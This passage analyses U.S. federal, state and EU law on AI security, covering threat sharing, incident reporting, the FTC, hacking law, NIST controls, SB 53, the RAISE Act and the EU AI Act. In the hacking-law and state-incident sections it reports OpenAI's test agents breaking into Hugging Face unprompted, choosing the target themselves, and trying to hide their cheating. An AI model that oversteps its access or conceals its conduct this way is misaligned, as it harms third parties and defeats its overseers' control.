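It is hard to trace any major change to a hearing. Trump signed the June order two days before the House met. The White House commitments and Hawley's announcement of a liability bill both came the day before the Senate hearing. OpenAI had promised a technical report on 21 July, before House Democrats sent their questions. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in November, would give outside researchers a greater role, as Hobbhahn had recommended in September. But the incidents had already created pressure for that.

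The hearings put specific problems on the record, such as the antitrust obstacle to fighting distillation, but were less successful at getting them fixed. In June, Ramirez asked how Congress could make decisions about AI when CISA had not finished its rule on reporting attacks, and in December Leiserson was still waiting for that rule.

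## Federal laws, orders and standards that apply now

Congress wrote most of the law relevant to the security of AI systems for other purposes, which makes Burlison's question about gaps in existing law fairly easy to answer here. These laws may apply to an AI developer because it owns a computer that someone broke into, makes promises to customers, or supplies the government.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who enforces it | What it misses |
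|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 information-sharing act | Companies that choose to share threat data | Removal of personal details | Courts, which dismiss lawsuits over proper sharing | Developers that keep quiet, and perhaps distillation |
| 2022 incident-reporting law | Critical infrastructure companies, once the rule is final | A report within 72 hours | CISA | Attacks that nobody notices |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Most businesses | No unfair or deceptive practices | FTC | Theft of weights that hurts no consumer |
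| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Anyone who uses a computer | No intentional break-ins | Justice Department, and victims who sue | Break-ins that no person intended |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies | A voluntary review scheme for developers | The White House, over agencies only | Models that developers never release |
| September 2026 accord | Six companies, by promise | Internal controls and outside auditors | No one, by law | Every other developer |
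| NIST guidance | Federal agencies, and suppliers whose contracts include it | Security controls | Agencies and contracting officers | Systems outside government work |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | The Defense Department and its AI suppliers | Security rules for military AI | The department | Developers without defence contracts |

### Sharing threat data under a law that keeps expiring

Developers that share information about distillation or other attacks risk antitrust claims and lawsuits over the shared data. The 2015 information-sharing act reduces both risks. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), a court must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving threat data as the act allows. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) adds that the act gives companies antitrust protection and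 exempts the shared data from public-records requests. In return, companies must remove personal information from the data they share.

Sharing is voluntary. A company that receives a warning has no duty under the act to pass it on or do anything about it.

The protection applies to "cyber threat indicators", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describe broadly enough to cover most attacks on AI. They include any method of defeating a security control, so a developer could probably share a working jailbreak, the address of a web page with hidden instructions, or the name of a malicious package. But the act does not mention AI, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some observers want Congress to expand the definitions so that companies know what they can share.

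Distillation is harder to fit within the definition of a "cybersecurity threat", which requires an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition also excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service", which may cover someone who opens one ordinary account and trains a model on the answers. The alleged Chinese campaigns went further by using fraudulent accounts and jailbreaks. Even so, they obtained most of the copied material through normal answers, so a cautious lawyer could doubt that they harmed the confidentiality of any system or information.

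The act also lets companies take defensive measures on their own systems, provided those measures don't substantially harm anyone else's. A provider would face little legal risk for giving shorter reasoning to users it suspected of distilling its model, but it might lose the act's protection if it planted false answers to ruin the model being trained on them.

These protections have had an unstable legal basis since the act's original ten-year term ended.

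| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expires for the first time |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extends it to 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expires again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs a renewal to 30 September |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moves the expiry date to 11 December |
| 8 December 2026 | House members introduce a spending bill with another extension |

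After the first lapse, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another, which came less than three months later. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) dates the second gap from 30 January to 3 February. The February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had kept sharing information were therefore protected after the fact, but they could not have counted on it at the time.

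Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported the law's autumn extension. As of 8 December, the law was due to expire that Friday unless Congress acted. Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reported that the new House bill would fund the government until 19 March.

The main obstacle to a longer renewal has been Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Paul would accept a long-term renewal only with a provision on speech. The Trump administration wants a multi-year renewal. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the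 protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill. Paul loses the chair when Democrats take over in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire to replace him. That makes a long renewal more likely, though a single senator can still slow a bill.

### Would an AI developer have to report a break-in?

A developer whose frontier model weights were stolen would not currently have to tell CISA. Only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to it, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will also require private companies to report incidents once CISA's rule takes effect.

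The Department of Homeland Security (2024) published a proposed version of the rule in April 2024. It would cover an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector if the organisation is larger than the government's size limit for a small business in its industry or, whatever its size, meets one of the criteria written for particular sectors.

Frontier developers would probably qualify under both the size and sector criteria. Information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and the leading developers are far too large to count as small businesses. One of the sector criteria covers any company that "knowingly provides or supports" information technology for the federal government. OpenAI, for example, agreed in August 2025 to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. Another criterion covers companies whose software runs with special privileges or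 has direct access to computing resources, as many AI agents do.

Fisher Phillips' *Silicon Valley Snapshot on Looming Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* quotes an industry group's complaint that the definition could cover companies that are not really critical infrastructure. The complaint is reasonable for a small firm that sells one program to one agency, but weaker for a company whose models run inside hospitals, banks and government departments.

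A covered company would have to report only a "substantial" incident, such as a serious loss of confidentiality or a disruption of its business. Applied to the attacks on AI systems, the proposed text gives uneven results:

| Event | Would the developer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights of a frontier model | Probably, as a substantial loss of confidentiality |
| A malicious package lets an intruder into the developer's network | Yes, because the text lists access through the supply chain |
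| A rival distils the model through customer accounts | Probably not, unless the traffic disrupts the service |
| Someone plants a backdoor through public web pages | Perhaps, but only after the developer discovers it |
| A hidden instruction makes an agent leak one user's email | Probably not, because the loss is too small |
| The developer's own agents break into another company | The duty would fall on the victim, if the rule covers it |

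The reporting duty in the last row falls on the company that "experiences" an incident, so in the Hugging Face case OpenAI would have had to consider reporting the damage to its own systems. Its staff found the takeover of the package server by 7 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI might have decided that losing control of one internal server was not substantial. It might also have relied on an exception for intrusions carried out in good faith at the owner's request, which is meant to protect penetration tests. That exception fits badly, because OpenAI had asked for the test but not for an attack on the server. Even a prompt report would have helped only if someone at CISA had understood it and called OpenAI within a day.

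The 72 hours begin when the company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report one. If CISA suspects that a company has not reported an incident, it can request information, issue a subpoena and go to court to enforce the subpoena. It can also refer the company to officials who decide whether it may keep receiving government contracts, and losing those would be the more serious threat for a developer with large federal customers.

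CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It sent a draft to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the draft was still under review on 10 November. CISA has not published the draft, and it is unclear how much the agency changed in response to criticism, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, another note by Wiley. In public meetings, CISA had asked whether it should cover companies by size at all, according to an analysis carried by Mondaq. If the agency stops using size as a criterion, coverage of AI developers will depend on whether they sell to the government or their software has privileged access. A developer that mainly trains models and sells chatbots to the public could then fall outside the rule.

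CISA improved its voluntary reporting form in the meantime. The version it announced on 9 November describes attacks using terms from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods from the research organisation MITRE. Those terms should work for reporting the theft of a model's weights through a stolen password. MITRE describes attacks on AI models mainly in a separate catalogue, ATLAS, so a company reporting a prompt injection may have to explain it in its own words.

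### What the FTC can do about weak security

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives its customers if it misleads them about something that matters to their decisions, for example by claiming to encrypt their chats when it doesn't. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

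The FTC has long applied these tests to ordinary cybersecurity. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment details of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no power over its security, but a federal appeals court disagreed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required "reasonable" security without specifying how to achieve it, so a judge could not have decided whether LabMD had obeyed. An order to an AI developer would therefore have to name specific measures, such as separating tests from the internet, and technical changes could soon make some of them obsolete.

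Section 5 works best when an attack on an AI system hurts the people who use it. Grok's developer knew for two months that web pages could be used to steal its customers' chat histories, and a company in that position would be an obvious target for an unfairness case. Section 5 is poorly suited to the theft of model weights, because the developer suffers the immediate loss and consumers may be harmed only later and indirectly, if at all. The FTC would have a better case if the developer had promised its customers more security than it provided.

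The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, though it can seek fines if the company later breaks an order.

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. An investigation doesn't establish that either company broke the law.

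The subpoenas may produce what House Democrats failed to get from OpenAI by letter. The FTC normally keeps such documents confidential, but its rules don't let it withhold them from congressional committees. From January, a Democratic committee chair could ask the FTC for the documents, which might be quicker than fighting OpenAI for them.

### A computer crime without a criminal

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, first passed in 1984 and much expanded in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. It criminalises intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

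An outsider who uses a stolen password to copy model weights clearly breaks this law, but an insider may not. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not violated the act because he was allowed to use the database, even if his reason was improper. An engineer who is allowed to open the weights and copies them for a rival could make the same argument. Prosecutors would have to rely on trade-secret law instead, as they did against the former Google engineer.

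The legality of distillation depends largely on what the distiller does after the provider objects. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the law at issue, but that Power violated it by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had withdrawn permission and blocked it. Distillers who open new accounts after a provider closes their old ones are acting much like Power. The ruling helps an American company sue an American reseller, but it does little against a developer in China that ignores the judgment.

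An attacker can poison data or inject a prompt without breaking into anything, by posting a comment on a public page or sending an email. The act also prohibits sending "information" to intentionally impair the integrity of a program or data, and a prosecutor could try to apply that provision to poisoned text. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the writer meant to damage a protected computer, and activists who post nonsense to confuse chatbots could say they never chose a target.

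When an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to, it is hard to find a person with the required intent. The law can still apply when a program does more harm than its author intended. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines across the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter computers without permission, even if he had not intended the damage.

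In the Hugging Face case, nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the access, since the agents chose the target themselves. The act covers reckless damage, but prosecutors must still prove that the access was intentional, so carelessness by OpenAI wouldn't be enough to convict it. An agent can't be a defendant, and a company is normally guilty only through what its employees or other human representatives did and intended. Paul Ohm's warning to the Senate about intent therefore applies to the country's main hacking law.

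If an employee had watched the agents enter Hugging Face and let them continue because the results were useful, prosecutors could argue that the employee had adopted the intrusion. The alarm of 27 June is not enough to support that argument, because it came two weeks before the intrusion and concerned OpenAI's own server.

Victims can't easily sue under the act for carelessness, because Congress barred claims under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. Hugging Face could try a claim under state negligence law instead. It would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused its losses, but not that anyone intended the break-in.

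### A voluntary review that may work like a licence

President Trump had planned to sign the 2 June 2026 executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying that parts of it could get in the way of America's lead over China. The Miami Herald's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* reported that the administration had considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea.

Under the final order, the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA develop benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. They also set up a scheme through which developers can submit such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Developers and agencies jointly choose these organisations, which get early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute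 fixes.

The order's mandatory parts apply to the government's own computers. CISA must issue directives that bind civilian agencies, and the Defense Department must prioritize protecting its networks. The order mainly addresses what powerful models can do to other software, so it does little to protect the models themselves from theft or poisoning. It also does not cover models that developers never release, such as OpenAI's research model.

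A president can't create a licensing system for private companies without a law from Congress, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result of the order as a "de facto" licensing system. The review is optional, but the same government also investigates developers, buys their products and decides how to respond when something goes wrong. A company that released a model without review, or against officials' advice, would risk losing the government's goodwill in all three roles. If every major developer waits for officials to finish before releasing a model, the review works much like a licence.

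A licensing law would normally set out who needs a licence, how long the decision may take and how an applicant can appeal. Conner wrote in October that the administration had not published its framework, and that it was unclear which models it covered and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. Secrecy makes informal pressure harder to challenge, because a developer can't show that officials have gone beyond their own rules. It also makes the scheme hard for Congress to oversee. Some outside groups and Senator Josh Hawley responded to the scheme's weak legal basis by calling for mandatory reviews.

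On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists its commitments as internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the companies are to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

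The auditors will therefore arrive a month before anyone has settled the minimum they should check. That is workable if they spend January learning how each company operates, but any audit that starts before the minimum is settled will have to use the company's own standards. Whether the accord protects model weights will depend on the standards auditors use. The government would learn far more if auditors had to try to copy weights out of a company's systems than if they had to review its written policies.

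No agency can fine a company merely for breaking the accord. But a company that advertises independent audits and then doesn't have them done could face a deception case under Section 5. Developers that didn't sign, including those that publish their models' weights, have made no enforceable promise.

### How NIST guidance becomes a duty

In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile helps an organisation decide which outcomes to work on first, such as knowing where its training data came from or being able to restore a clean model after an attack.

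NIST's control overlays are more detailed. Each overlay adapts selected controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. This approach is sensible because agencies and contractors already know the catalogue, and an AI system needs most of the same controls as any other software.

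Control AC-6 covers least privilege, the principle that would have kept Maria's assistant out of her old mail. It illustrates how voluntary guidance can become compulsory:

1. NIST publishes AC-6 in its catalogue. A private company can ignore it.
2. Federal law requires agencies to follow NIST's security standards for their own systems. An agency has to apply AC-6 to any system in which a breach would do moderate or serious harm, including one with an AI agent.
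3. An agency that buys an AI service through the cloud normally requires the supplier to meet controls from the same catalogue. The supplier then needs to satisfy AC-6 to win the business.
4. Defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet a related list, Special Publication 800-171, which also includes least privilege. A clause in the contract makes this a duty.
5. If a contractor knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid, the government can sue under the False Claims Act and recover up to three times its losses.

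NIST cannot punish anyone in this chain. The duty comes from the agency's legal obligations and the supplier's contract. An overlay for AI agents could clarify the duty by defining least privilege for a model that chooses its own tools. Least privilege would still be hard to enforce on web agents, which work through clicks and keystrokes.

Procurement requirements also apply only to the systems that the contract covers. A developer might run a well-protected copy of its model for the government while its researchers test a more capable version on a poorly protected network. Stealing that version would be just as useful to a thief.

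### Security duties in the defence acts

Congress began closing some of these gaps for military AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Defense Department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses. The policy must address threats that older security rules seldom mention, including model tampering, prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction and supply chain attacks.

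Section 1513 requires the department to develop a framework of physical and digital security for the AI it buys, covering insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The department can then apply the framework to suppliers through its procurement rules. This is the closest that federal law has come to a security standard for model weights. The framework builds on NIST's existing guidance, so contractors don't have to adopt a separate system. The act leaves the technical details to the department, so the protection a developer must provide will depend on the contract terms.

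Section 1532 separately bars the department from using AI made by DeepSeek or its affiliate High-Flyer. The department can easily check a government phone for a named app, but it is harder to detect a model that another company built on DeepSeek's published weights and sold under its own name. The department would therefore need suppliers to disclose which models their products are based on.

The fiscal 2026 act has little effect on companies that don't sell AI to the military. Even if a company does, a contract to supply one model doesn't give the Pentagon a general right to inspect the servers where the company trains its next model.

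## State and European laws that already require AI security

Developers that don't sell to the Pentagon face more specific security duties under state law than under federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require large developers to publish a plan for protecting model weights and follow it, but none sets a minimum level of protection. The European Union does require developers to protect their most capable models adequately, but it leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code.

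### Three laws built on one template

The three state laws share most of their wording. Each defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so an efficiently trained model can fall below the threshold. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

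| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Computation threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred |
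| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties in all three laws apply only to large ones.

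New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one the state ended up with. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised that version because it required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, not just to describe them. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* put its maximum penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December 2025 and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced most of the act with text close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

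California had a similar experience in 2024, when its governor vetoed a much more demanding bill. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest state proposals had failed while those close to existing industry practice became law.

### A duty to publish and a duty to protect

California's SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. New York's version, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats this requirement but calls for a description "in detail".

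Neither clause sets a standard for how hard the weights must be to steal. A law that did might require two people to approve any copying of the weights, or require the developer to withstand the criminal groups and insiders in RAND's SL3. A regulator could then penalise a company for weak security. Under SB 53, the state attorney general first has to find out what the company promised. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

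SB 53's weight clause leaves the choice of security level to the developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which predates SB 53, recommended SL2 for most dangerous abilities, but SL1 or SL4 would also have satisfied the clause. If a developer only "recommended" a level in a framework under SB 53, as Google did, its lawyers could argue that falling short of a recommendation doesn't break a commitment.

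SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, not just publish it. A company that promises two-person approval for copying model weights breaks the law if it lets one engineer copy them alone. This makes promises enforceable, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune in September 2026 that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

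SB 53 also lets developers redact whatever they need to protect their cybersecurity, provided they explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. That is sensible, but the public may see less of the part on weights than of any other. The clause's use of "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It probably refers to weights that the developer has not published, including those of a model that customers use online. But SB 53 also uses "release date" for the day a model becomes available, so a developer could argue that the clause stops applying to a model at launch.

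The clause would cover an intruder who altered a finished model to add a backdoor. It applies poorly to poisoned training data, because the developer's own authorised training run builds the effects of that data into the weights. It does not mention distillation, stolen research notes or prompt injection.

### When a theft counts as an incident

Under all three laws, copying a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it without physically harming anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the definition. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* listed unauthorised access to weights among the events that the original act would have required developers to report within 72 hours. The 2026 amendment added the injury condition.

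The state laws require developers to report a stolen model only if someone is hurt, which defeats much of the purpose of a report. A report is most useful in the first days after a theft, when officials can warn other developers and look for the same intruder elsewhere. By the time someone is hurt, the thief may have had the model for a year, and investigators may be unable to prove which copy caused the harm. The federal rule that CISA is still finishing would probably cover such a theft even if no one has been hurt, which would make it stronger than the state laws on this point.

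It is less clear whether the laws cover the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. But the laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. It is debatable whether the agents' conduct showed a materially greater risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Either way, OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly well before a 15-day deadline would have expired.

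Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. California may pass them to the federal government, so a congressional committee could ask for them, but the state can refuse.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

If the public can't see how a company protects its weights, someone inside the company has to notice when it breaks a security promise. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report problems to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to address them. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it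 monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed the group it protects. A security engineer who guards model weights should qualify, but a product designer who finds an unprotected copy on a shared drive probably would not. "Illusion" still seems too strong, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including SB 53, to the authorities. The remaining gap is for people outside the covered group who see something dangerous but legal, which could easily happen because SB 53 lets companies choose their own level of security.

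Neither law clearly protects an employee who talks to an outside research group such as METR, the issue in Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI. SB 53 also doesn't specify whether "a federal authority" includes Congress. California's general law does protect testimony about legal violations to a public body holding an inquiry, so an engineer would be safer answering a committee's invitation than contacting its staff unprompted.

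The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of these protections but leaves out the rule on the burden of proof. It also appears to contain a drafting mistake. The section that keeps whistleblowers' reports out of public records refers to Section 30, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court would probably correct for this, but an employee might not want to rely on that.

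Illinois's main addition is an independent safety audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says no earlier state law required of frontier developers. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows the act's rules on frameworks, including whether it keeps its own commitments. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company. The company must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes away.

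Under the act, an auditor could compare a developer's access records for its model weights with its published promise, which no outsider can do now. But the act doesn't require anyone to try to steal the weights, and a company with modest promises could pass easily. After the audit, the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends the same version to the state. If state officials ask for the report, the company may still keep its cybersecurity redactions, so the officials who enforce the act might never read the findings on weights.

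California and New York both considered compulsory outside evaluation and dropped it before their final texts, according to CSIS.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets different security duties for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the most capable general models.

Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must make these systems resilient to outsiders who try to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned data, tampered models, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The article covers more of the attacks in NIST's catalogue than any of the state laws does. It doesn't name prompt injection, but the general duty would cover a hidden instruction that changes what a system does.

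Companies don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards for meeting them were late. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay supports Eric Burlison's warning to the House in December that regulations take years to develop.

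Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in this category, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A company can breach this duty by protecting its weights poorly, even if it never promised better security. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

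"Adequate" is vague, so the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that companies can use to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that their protection is adequate.

Under the code, a signatory first sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. An earlier draft had named SL3 outright. The signatory then adopts measures to meet the goal. The code's list includes:

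- a register of every device and place that holds the weights
- encryption and multi-factor authentication
- limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces with access to the weights
- background checks on staff with access
- outside security reviews and attempted break-ins by specialists

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose. The code also resolves the ambiguity in California's term "unreleased" by requiring protection until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

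The code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since there is little reason to guard a model when a thief can download a better one. But public models have been catching up within months, so a developer may no longer be required to protect last year's flagship model while customers still rely on it.

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, within five days of learning of the model's involvement, even if nobody was injured. CSIS concluded that the EU system covers more models, risks and harms than any state law. The EU system is weaker on models that never reach the market, because its rules depend largely on a provider offering a model in Europe, whereas the American laws explicitly cover risks from a developer's internal use. SB 53 would more easily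 cover OpenAI's research model, if OpenAI had used enough computation to train it.

### The first year of SB 53

The clearest public dispute over compliance concerns OpenAI, which published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In it, the company promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year.

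OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and described the new one as an explanation of how its practices matched legal requirements. This answer is weak on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they make under their frameworks, along with the results, so assigning the tiers privately would not have been enough. The omission on manipulation matters less because the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover manipulation.

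If the attorney general sued and won on three violations, the penalties could not exceed $3 million, which is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large developer. Damage to a company's reputation or the risk of losing a government contract is probably a stronger deterrent.

The allegation doesn't involve weight security, but it shows which promises outsiders can check. The Midas Project only had to compare two public documents. If OpenAI had stopped requiring a second person to approve access to its weights, no watchdog could have found out by reading a system card.

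*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a large team led by Scott Singer, described SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. The report called the law a critical first step, but said California still had to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also listed basic choices the state had yet to get right, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. After ten months, California therefore still relied more on trusting companies' claims than on verifying them. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic and the state office that receives the incident reports.

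In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Europe's delayed standards support that view. But a broad duty to protect model weights from criminals and insiders would still apply as models changed, and regulators could update the technical measures separately.

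Better evidence should soon come from California. From 1 January 2027, its emergency services office must send the legislature an annual summary of incidents, and the attorney general must send one of whistleblowers' reports. Both will be anonymous and aggregated. A theft of model weights normally counts as an incident only after someone is hurt, so a summary that lists no thefts would be weak evidence that none had happened.

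### One national rule or a state floor

The case for a single national rule is stronger for security than for many other parts of AI policy. Developers keep copies of a model in several states, and a foreign thief can target the least protected copy. Federal agencies have specialists who can test a company's defences and classified information about these attackers, while a state emergency office has neither. Each additional office that receives a report about a weakness is another place hackers can steal the report from.

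Compliance costs are another objection. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described the act as part of "an emerging patchwork" of state laws. Connecticut has also adopted rules for frontier developers (Engine, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026), and more state laws may follow. Thierer told Congress at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that one or two large states should not be able to impose their rules on the whole country.

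The three states' security duties are still fairly consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. A company can write one framework with New York's level of detail, use it in all three states, and send each state the same short incident report within 72 hours. Illinois's audit requirement is the only large extra cost, and it adds a check that the other states lack.

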